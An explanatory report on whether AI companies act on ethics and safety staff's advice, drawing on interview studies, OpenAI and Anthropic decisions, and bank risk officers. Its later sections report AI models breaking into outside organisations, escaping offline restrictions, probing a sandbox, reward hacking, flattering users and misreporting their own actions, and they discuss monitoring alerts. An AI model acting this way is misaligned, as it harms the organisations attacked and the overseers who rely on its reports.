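These samples are small and lopsided. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. All five groups found some of their interviewees through other interviewees, so one frustrated employee may have referred them to another. Two of the three researchers who studied the 16 advocates at one company also worked there. That probably made the advocates more candid but makes the findings harder to apply elsewhere, although the six advocates from other organisations had very similar complaints.

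The researchers also relied on what people told them, and an ethics specialist may remember a rejected request as more sensible than it was. The researchers heard little from senior executives, who might have had good reasons for turning some requests down.

Most of the interviewees worked on issues such as fairness, privacy and harmful content. None of the five research groups set out to study people who test the most advanced models for catastrophic risks. The researchers kept the employers anonymous, so some interviewees may have worked at companies that build such models. But safety staff at those companies often have technical skills that are hard to find and a published safety framework to cite, so their advice may have more influence.

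### From volunteers to release procedures

In 2019 much of this work depended on volunteers. Eleven of the 26 people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues did it outside their official jobs, and more than half worked on it alone. Many volunteers on one team had trouble describing it in their performance reviews. Companies usually acted only in response to bad publicity or legal pressure, so some employees would ask in a meeting what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to be deployed.

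Ahlawat and colleagues describe some companies that had formal procedures by 2023. Product teams had to submit test results and risk assessments at several points before a release, and named people had to approve them. Senior leaders read some of these documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked only its best results.

A formal procedure did not always give ethics staff a say in the outcome. One applied scientist at a company with clear guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before the deadline. The scientist recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

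### How low standing weakens advice

Problems often start when ethics staff learn of product plans late. Ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said they relied on personal contacts to learn what product teams were planning, and one product manager said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Staff who worked inside product or engineering departments found it easier to keep up with those plans. But one team that tried working closely with product teams on several projects joined each at a different stage, with different access and resources.

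Consulting staff late changes the advice they give. In an interview with Ahlawat and colleagues, an engineer whom product teams usually contacted late described focusing on fixes that were still possible and spending less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. A company that looked only at its records might conclude that the ethics team had never wanted bigger changes.

Ethics staff who do find out in time often have no right to demand a review. Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva (all interviewees' names are pseudonyms), a director at a large technology company whose work relied heavily on automation. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, though academics had repeatedly criticised algorithms in his part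 of the company for racial bias.

The same researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few to support a general estimate, but managers are unlikely to ask for advice from a team they don't know exists.

Without a right to a review, staff depend on other teams' goodwill. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that she needed engineers' help but could not message them too often. Ahlawat and colleagues report that a product team at another company would not give ethics staff access to a version of the product that matched what customers would use, so the ethics staff had to write their own software to collect its answers.

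Goodwill also affects which products get attention. Ethics staff in several of the studies spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others. One advocate told Duran and colleagues that working with people who didn't care was so draining that the advocate now focused on those who did. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a careless team may get less scrutiny than a conscientious one.

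Even willing engineers want to know what to aim for. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended software that compares a model's performance across groups of people, engineers asked him whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed answer, whereas the engineers' business targets were precise. Dave, the trust-and-safety worker, had once heard that everything would change if the chief executive could be persuaded to make fairness one of the company's main targets.

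A reorganisation can undo the progress staff have made. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship at a large technology company, and nobody could tell him enough about earlier projects to keep him from repeating them. He thought the company treated its staff like its website, constantly trying small changes to see which improved its figures. After a reorganisation, a new product manager may also not honour what the previous one agreed to.

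### Product managers who think someone else decides

Ethics staff direct much of this effort at product managers, whom they see as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is ready. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed tended to see themselves instead as guardrails who uphold standards set by people above them. Some assumed that specialists had already dealt with the ethical questions. Peter, one of the interviewees, said that so many teams were involved before a launch that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool as responsible.

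This could leave nobody in charge, even if everyone involved could honestly say they behaved responsibly. Suppose an engineer notices a problem and leaves it to the product manager, who assumes the ethics team would have objected if it mattered. The ethics team has sent its findings to the product manager and is waiting for a decision.

Product managers do have a reason to play down their power, since having less of it makes them less to blame. The interviewees in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said product teams usually made the final decision. Both groups may be right, because a product manager might be able to refuse a two-day test but not to move the launch date. An ethics specialist who asks her for a month's delay may then be asking the wrong person.

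Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product jobs through a website that pays participants. About half described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. When asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, 77% chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility meant. Nearly half (47%) said they had taken steps to protect private data, which one person can do without slowing a launch. Only 14% had tried to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, which takes specialists and time and so usually needs approval from management.

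People whose companies had a policy on generative AI had about 14.4 times the odds of reporting such attack tests. The researchers overstate this result when they say a policy made the practice up to fourteen times more likely, because odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10% of people at companies without a policy reported these tests, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives about 1.6 to 1, or 62% of people at companies with a policy, roughly six times the share.

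The survey can't show that the policies caused the testing because, as the researchers acknowledge, a company worried about its models might introduce both at once. Many respondents also worked outside the technology industry and may have used AI only for everyday office tasks. Google funded the study, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees, though the researchers promised the interviewees that the company would not see the data.

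### How often companies ignore advice

According to Ali and colleagues, 80% of the algorithm auditors surveyed in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. The figure is often cited as the share of auditors who have seen companies ignore their advice.

The 80% figure is the share of auditors who have had at least one recommendation ignored. It shows that the experience is common among auditors, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to each of them or what share of all recommendations companies ignore. If 100 auditors each made 20 recommendations, and 80 of them had one ignored while the other 20 had none ignored, the survey result would be 80%, but companies would have ignored only 80 of 2,000 recommendations, or 4%. The result would still be 80% if those 80 auditors had all their recommendations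 ignored.

The interviews suggest that whether companies act on advice depends on what it would change. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem rarely interferes with anyone's plans. One team managed to add a fairness measure to the system its company used to test product changes, but a member of the team said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

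Product teams also partly accepted some requests. In one case, ethics staff feared misuse of a new generative AI product and wanted to restrict its inputs and outputs. The product team considered this freedom an exciting feature and kept it, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. At another company, someone added a list of blocked words shortly before public demonstrations of major products, and the list broke other systems. Someone counting accepted recommendations could record both cases as successes.

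Many of the ethics staff did not want to make the final decision. They thought their job was to provide good information, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. One was frustrated when teams cut corners to move faster but still said product managers should decide. By contrast, participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop recommended giving staff at several levels the power to veto. However, they had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, so they were not a representative sample of the industry.

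Staff often never learned what happened to their advice, or why. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies track this. For instance, a company could count how often managers approve product changes that exceed its limit for bias. Executives would learn more from that number than from the number of reviews the ethics team had completed.

### Tactics that work without authority

Ethics staff who lack authority can rely on another team's. Many companies already require a privacy review before a launch, partly because privacy staff got legal backing earlier. An ethics team can add its own questions to the privacy review form, a tactic that researchers call piggybacking. Ahlawat and colleagues describe it, drawing partly on earlier research by Deng and others. At one company they studied, the responsible AI review had become a step in the release process, alongside reviews of privacy, security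 and accessibility.

Suppose a product team must fill in a privacy form before using customers' data, and the ethics team adds a question about whether the product will help decide who gets a job or a loan. If the team answers yes, the form goes to a specialist, who asks for tests. The specialist hears about the product months before launch without knowing anyone on the team. The product manager doesn't have to care about fairness to answer the question, and the form will still be in use after the next reorganisation.

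Teams can fill in the form without much thought. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had mixed feelings about checklists and valued them mainly because an answer could alert an expert, who would then talk to the team. The tactic also depends on executives. At some companies, a review was optional at first, and ethics staff urged teams to try it. It became compulsory only when leaders backed it.

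Ethics staff can also make their request sound like something the product team already wants. Kate, who had held ethics-related jobs at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Duran and colleagues describe a team that had thought of responsible AI as extra work until an advocate pointed out that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails was already a responsible AI measure.

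Duran and colleagues list 14 such strategies. One advocate would show executives a table with 50 rows, all marked red, to make clear how far behind the company was, then explain how many people and how much time it would take to improve. Others wrote a single page or a few slides that a sympathetic manager could take to a meeting the advocates weren't invited to. An advocate compared their company's policy on responsible AI to a hammer, and preferred to tap a nail gently into place and let someone else finish the job.

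A crisis can give ethics staff more power for a while. During elections or public unrest, companies worry more about their reputation and let these staff change products with less argument. During one such period, an engineer built a tool to distinguish types of sensitive content, and it later grew into a broader project. The drawback is that somebody may already have been hurt, or the company embarrassed, before the staff can act.

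Advocates chose these examples themselves, and the studies did not compare the tactics. A polite request might have worked just as well on a manager who was already sympathetic. Careful wording can also fail. An advocate who had grown up in East Africa worked with managers on a business case arguing that customers cared about the problem, but the executive who received it kept insisting that the presentation accused the company's technology of racism.

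Involving a lawyer may be the strongest tactic. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." The lawyer can name a regulator that might investigate and a penalty the company might pay, so the harm no longer sounds speculative.

### One request by two routes

The following example is invented. Six weeks before Kestrel's launch, a member of the responsible AI team finds that the code Kestrel writes fails 18% of the time when users give instructions in Bengali, compared with 6% in English. Reducing the difference would take three engineers five weeks.

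First, suppose she raises it as a moral concern. She tells the product manager that it is unfair to sell Bengali speakers a tool that serves them so badly. He agrees and asks what failure rate would be fair, but the company has never set one. He asks whether any customers have complained, but none have, because Kestrel isn't on sale yet. He puts the problem on the list for the next version. Two months later he moves to another department, and his successor deletes everything on the list that has no deadline.

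Now suppose she raises it as a compliance risk. She shows a company lawyer her test results and the draft advertisement, which promises that Kestrel is "equally reliable in 40 languages". The lawyer warns the product manager, who calls the researcher within the hour, that the claim could mislead customers and break consumer protection law. The product manager removes the claim, which takes five minutes, because making it true would take five weeks.

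The legal warning got her a quick response, and Bengali speakers will no longer see a false promise, but their product is no better. A rule that required the result she wanted would have helped her more. If Kestrel's developer had signed a contract with a bank in Dhaka that guaranteed a failure rate below 8% in Bengali, changing the advertisement would not have helped, and the product manager would have needed the engineers to reduce the failures.

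### Requests that fit no business reason

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result of these tactics "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest working version of a product. Ethics staff get the improvements that also reduce legal risk or please customers. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

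Small groups do badly under this arrangement, because the case for quality often depends on how many users a change would affect. One engineer wanted to help people find local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because there was too little of it to improve the team's main metrics. Bengali speakers might face the same problem if they made up 1% of Kestrel's customers, even if the tool failed them far more often than it failed other customers.

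Legal work can also displace a team's other work. Another interviewee worked on helping users understand how an AI system reached its decisions until the team switched to compliance. This person said the team was now doing the right thing for the company, but not for the people who would use its products. A company may even cause harm by reducing its own risk. For example, if it blocks every mention of certain identities to avoid offensive answers, those groups disappear from the product.

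Ethics staff can't present every request as a product improvement. Several people told Ali and colleagues about a feature that they thought should not have used AI. An ethics specialist who has built her reputation on helping teams improve their products will find it awkward to tell a team to abandon one.

Safety staff may have more success when they appeal to compliance. If a manager at a large developer wants to skip a test that the company's safety framework promises, a tester can point to a possible fine under California's law. But an alignment researcher who worries about something the framework doesn't mention can't cite that law, and would have to persuade colleagues one by one, like most of the ethics staff in these studies.

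That kind of persuasion is tiring, especially for people who do it on top of their normal jobs. Only eight of the 22 advocates Duran and colleagues interviewed had responsible AI in their job descriptions. One said that asking for resources and "getting shut down over and over again" damaged people's self-esteem, and several wondered how long they could continue. Some people in Rakova and colleagues' study left their organisations within a year of being interviewed.

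Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to find a serious problem just before a launch one day and have to report it without protection from the consequences. He also thought that people in his position were often too junior to be deciding whether to stop a product.

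## What happened to safety advice in particular decisions

Employers are anonymous in the interview studies, so nobody can compare an interviewee's warning with the product that followed. Journalists and the companies have published enough to make that comparison for a few decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 and again in 2025, OpenAI's executives went ahead with versions of its GPT-4o model despite some staff members' misgivings. In 2026 both companies stopped work several times, mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

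### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders chose a date in May 2024 to launch GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. The launch was the first major occasion to use the company's Preparedness Framework, then five months old. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that, according to three people familiar with the launch, members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

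The testers fitted their work into a single week, although employees complained. A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week had been long enough to complete the tests. He had anticipated the problem and gone to the company's leaders in April, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed, and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

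The team got money and a backup model, but no extra time. The backup was useful because testers could report a bad result without ruining the launch, though it would not have helped with a danger that took two weeks to find.

Nobody in the article claimed that the tests had missed such a danger, and the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. Executives overrode a request for more time, which is less serious than overriding a finding. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners, said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and promised to allow more time in future. The disputed Financial Times report that OpenAI had shortened its tests came out the following April.

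### The testers who thought an update felt wrong

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, behaviour researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch a new version of a model. Before a release, experienced model designers try the new version to judge its behavior. Some of them had reported that this one "felt" slightly off, though they had not identified sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also had good results from its automated tests and from an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the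 company compares their reactions with those of other users. It relied on these results and launched, which it later described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the tests over the designers' judgment.

OpenAI could easily have followed the designers' advice, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o, the same one that OpenAI restored a few days later. The designers knew the product well and saw it before launch, as supporters of embedding recommend, but they had no number to put beside the A/B results.

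The A/B test results were also less independent than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model more agreeable. The test measured, among other things, whether users gave the model a thumbs-up, so a model trained on those ratings was bound to do well on that measure.

OpenAI changed its rules afterwards, promising to treat deception and made-up answers as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company had used tests for deception and made-up answers more to track progress.

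### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it had not been using them in all its own research.

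Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided job by job what else could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of the same effort.

After a few days of testing Astra, its next major model, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, attributed this conclusion to test results and "expert assessments" without naming the experts. The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company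 had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The companies were under pressure both to slow down and to carry on. The White House was working out how to evaluate models before their release, and an official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay. Members of Congress were calling for new controls, and Rep. Lieu's office was promoting an AI Kill Switch Act. But OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. When OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August, Axios noted that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on.

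OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra was indeed Critical. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI said it had put the new requirements in place before the restart. The company had also collected much stronger evidence by then. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but the testers worried that it had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws.

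The safeguards changed what customers received. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI declined to say exactly when customers would get the ordinary version, which lacks the hacking features reserved for testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also required an alignment test, which it described as "blocking", before employees could use Astra.

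### GPT-6.1 Astra and a late response to an alarm

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of an earlier model, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

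The tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its task without permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. It was also less likely to give up when a task became hard, which is what customers want from a model that works for hours on its own. Jain called this a trade-off. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and describing its work.

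The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, an awkward time to withdraw a product. Still, it hurt OpenAI less than withdrawing an entirely new model would have, because the company could keep selling the first Astra. News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or scrapped it. In November, OpenAI said it was taking more time to meet its standards, which fits a delay better.

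Another halt had begun the week before, for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

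If this alert had the highest priority, staff exceeded OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm by about two hours. That would be an example of decoupling only if such delays were common, and one case is not enough to tell whether they were. Even a system as fast as Control Room would not have helped much if staff had spent those two and a half hours deciding whether to stop the run.

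The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so outsiders could not tell how long the pause would last.

### Anthropic's halts before and after July

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, says the company had stopped or reversed some work well before the summer. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic took these as signs that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the work properly. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

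A larger problem followed in the spring, when Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its staff and software could check them. Environments are simulated tasks, and a model practises on thousands of them. Some could not be solved without cheating, so a model that trained on them might learn to cheat. In April the company froze all changes to its main set of environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and put each one back only after someone had fixed it.

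Some warnings were still dismissed by mistake. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes treated the flags as false alarms, and models went on training in those environments for longer than they should have. This could happen without anyone senior rejecting a recommendation, because a reviewer with a long queue of flags could make the mistake alone. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect checks contributed to the incidents in July.

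Also in April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, when necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work. Few safety staff have had that much control over engineers' time. It may have helped that better security also protected Anthropic's own models from theft, so executives did not have to choose between the public's interest and the company's.

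On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly suspended its own tests. It also paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

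The suspended tests were themselves safety work. Companies use them to learn how dangerous a model is, so stopping them leaves safety staff with less information, while product teams lose little unless a launch depends on the results. The training pause put more of the burden on the people building the next model.

Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and that couldn't be solved using only the permitted targets. Because its testers had not found the danger, executives can't be accused of ignoring advice about it.

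### Delays with no incident to blame

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would start training its next large model in January instead of November. He said no safety incident had caused the six-week delay, which would give staff time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay containing the announcement as a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development.

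Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to safety and security work, and was moving well over 100 in total, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It was also holding back the general release of some advanced models until it could detect misuse better. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called these "costly delays".

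Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic's shares jumped after it delayed its next AI model, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, when a delay might have been expected to frighten investors. The jump is weak evidence against the idea that markets always punish caution, because it reflects one day's trading and investors may have been reacting to something else or may have expected regulations that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

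Another of Amodei's announcements fits the argument about competition better. After training a more capable model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, but only for much more capable models. He was willing to accept a longer delay if his competitors had to do the same.

The essay is less useful as evidence about staff, because the chief executive made the announcement and news reports did not identify who, if anyone, had recommended the delay. Zarkesh and other critics had been pressing Anthropic to slow down, but deciding to postpone a huge training run takes longer than the four days between his open letter and the essay.

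In July 2025, OpenAI also delayed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, although no incident had prompted the delay. Shortly before the planned release, Sam Altman announced that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer. It had more reason for caution than with GPT-4o, because it could not withdraw an open-weight model after people had downloaded it.

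### Why executives listened when they did

In the table, "not named" means that the company's announcements did not identify the people who gave the advice.

| Decision | Who raised the concern, and with what authority | Cost of acting on it | Outside pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Safety staff; advice only | A later launch | A safety pledge to the White House | Tested for one week and launched in May |
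| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Model designers; advice only | Keeping the existing version for longer | None reported | Launched, then withdrew the update within days |
| Anthropic's training environments, April 2026 | Not named | About a month without changes | None reported | Froze and repaired the environments |
| OpenAI's research, July and August 2026 | Not named | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face | Paused, then resumed under stricter rules |
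| Astra, August 2026 | Testers and unnamed experts, supported by a written threshold | A slower release with limited features | The attack, the White House and Congress | Paused some work and restricted access |
| Anthropic's hacking tests and training, summer 2026 | Not named | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Break-ins by Claude | Suspended both, then resumed most of the work |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Staff responding to an automated alert, under a published procedure | Training and tool use until new safeguards were ready | Earlier incidents and calls for a slowdown | Stopped one run late, then paused much more |
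| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers and the head of safety systems; authority not stated | An October launch | Earlier incidents and calls for a slowdown | Withheld the model |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Not named; the chief executive announced it | At least six weeks | Public criticism and new shareholders | Postponed training |

Test results seem to have mattered a great deal. In 2025 the designers had only an impression, while the supporters of the launch had test results, and the supporters prevailed. In September 2026 Jain had test results too. GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because it misreported its own actions, a kind of problem that OpenAI had only tracked before the GPT-4o update went wrong. The rule that OpenAI adopted because of the designers may have helped Jain win her argument, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

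The same results might not have stopped a launch in a quieter year. By late September OpenAI had paused its training twice, its agents had been caught on government websites, and Altman had publicly supported a slowdown. Releasing a model with a worse record of staying within its authority would have been hard to defend. Jain's team got its way two months after OpenAI put it under a research executive, which supporters of embedding could cite in their favour. But safety became an emergency for the whole company during those same two months, so the reorganisation may have had nothing to do with the outcome.

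The written threshold itself had some effect in August. OpenAI introduced several controls right after the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not require monitoring of every use of Astra with tools until 7 August, when it decided the model might be Critical. Astra had taken no part in the attack. Without the threshold, executives could have argued that an unreleased model that had harmed no one needed no special treatment. The threshold had not helped in July because OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High in cybersecurity, and its rules for High models mainly concerned their release.

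Companies sometimes acted on safety problems without a public incident. Anthropic's February rollback and its April reforms came before the summer's disclosures. OpenAI also suspended employees' access to a long-running model whose failures included spending an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox so it could upload its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In these cases, as in the later attacks, staff could point to behaviour they had already seen, whereas the alignment researcher who wanted to disconnect Kestrel before training could not.

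It is much harder to tell whether anyone's personal standing made the difference, since the companies rarely name their advisers. The best evidence comes from 2024, when the Preparedness team's representative could not get the launch date moved, even though he could take his concerns straight to Murati and said that top executives fully supported his team.

### What the companies leave out

Leaks and official announcements reveal an unrepresentative sample of decisions. Suppose safety staff recommend 50 delays in a year and managers agree to 40. Nearly all of those last a day or two, and the company announces only two. Managers refuse the other ten, and one frustrated employee tells a journalist about one of them. The public hears of two successes and one failure. It would hear the same if managers had agreed to only ten delays and refused 40, provided the company still announced two and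 one employee still complained. The public therefore can't tell from these reports whether managers followed 80% of the advice or 20%.

Companies also choose when to tell the public. Anthropic disclosed its training pause about two weeks after insisting it did not need to slow down. According to KTVU, Google revealed in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update is candid, but the company published it when millions of people could already see that ChatGPT was flattering them.

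Even an honest company may get its first account wrong. In July, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, concluding after further experiments that its models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless. It also found a fourth break-in, from January, which its search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

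Anthropic has since given METR access to the transcripts and permission to interview employees for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR may be able to establish why the models behaved as they did. It would need to ask the employees it interviews whether anyone at Anthropic had warned about the outside partner's tests beforehand and, if so, what their manager replied.

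## What other industries show about independent and embedded risk staff

AI companies have reorganised their safety teams too recently for anyone to measure the results. Banks, NASA and companies that handle personal data have employed people to challenge risky decisions for much longer, and researchers and official investigators have studied what those people achieved.

### Chief risk officers at American banks

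A bank's chief risk officer, who belongs to the second of the three lines of defence, often has to oppose colleagues whose pay rises if a deal goes ahead. A trader can collect bonuses for years on a bet that occasionally loses a huge amount, and may have spent them before the loss happens.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether banks with stronger risk management did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They studied 72 publicly listed bank holding companies (parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They collected six measures for each bank in each year from company filings for 1994 to 2009.

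| Measure | How the researchers scored it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | Whether one official was responsible for risk across the whole bank | Yes in 80.6% of cases |
| Rank | Whether that official was an executive officer | Yes in 40.2% |
| High pay | Whether the official was among the five best-paid executives | Yes in 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The official's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's | 31.3% |
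| Board expertise | Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance | Yes in 30.7% |
| Board activity | Whether that committee met more often than the average for all banks | Yes in 43.9% |

They combined these into one index with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to decide which measures mattered most.

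The researchers used the ratio of the risk officer's pay to the chief executive's as a proxy for the risk officer's power. If the chief executive earns $2 million and the risk officer $600,000, the ratio is 0.3. Banks had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so when the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed she earned slightly less than the fifth.

Ellul and Yerramilli describe the index as a measure of strength and independence, but it does not include the risk officer's reporting line. A well-paid risk officer might still depend on the chief executive for her job. The index therefore measures standing more than independence, although its two items about the board capture some oversight from outside management.

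Their main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the typical distance from the average) had tail risk 5.4% lower in one analysis and 13.2% lower in another. For a bank with average tail risk, that would mean a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% on those days instead of 4.7%.

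The same difference in the index before the crisis was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk during it. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and were more profitable. But the researchers warn that their estimates for the crisis do not account for hidden differences between banks and may not apply to ordinary years. An initial result that banks with higher scores held fewer risky mortgage securities disappeared when the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

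Shareholders in the banks with stronger risk management earned higher returns during the crisis but not in other years. An AI company might likewise fund good safety work for years before its investors saw any benefit.

### Whether strong risk officers or cautious banks deserve the credit

A bank with a cautious culture may both take fewer risks and appoint a strong risk officer, who then gets credit for caution that was there before she arrived. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster.

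The researchers dealt with this problem by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture. The 13.2% figure comes from that comparison. But a bank's attitude can also change. A new chief executive might sell risky investments and promote the risk officer in the same year.

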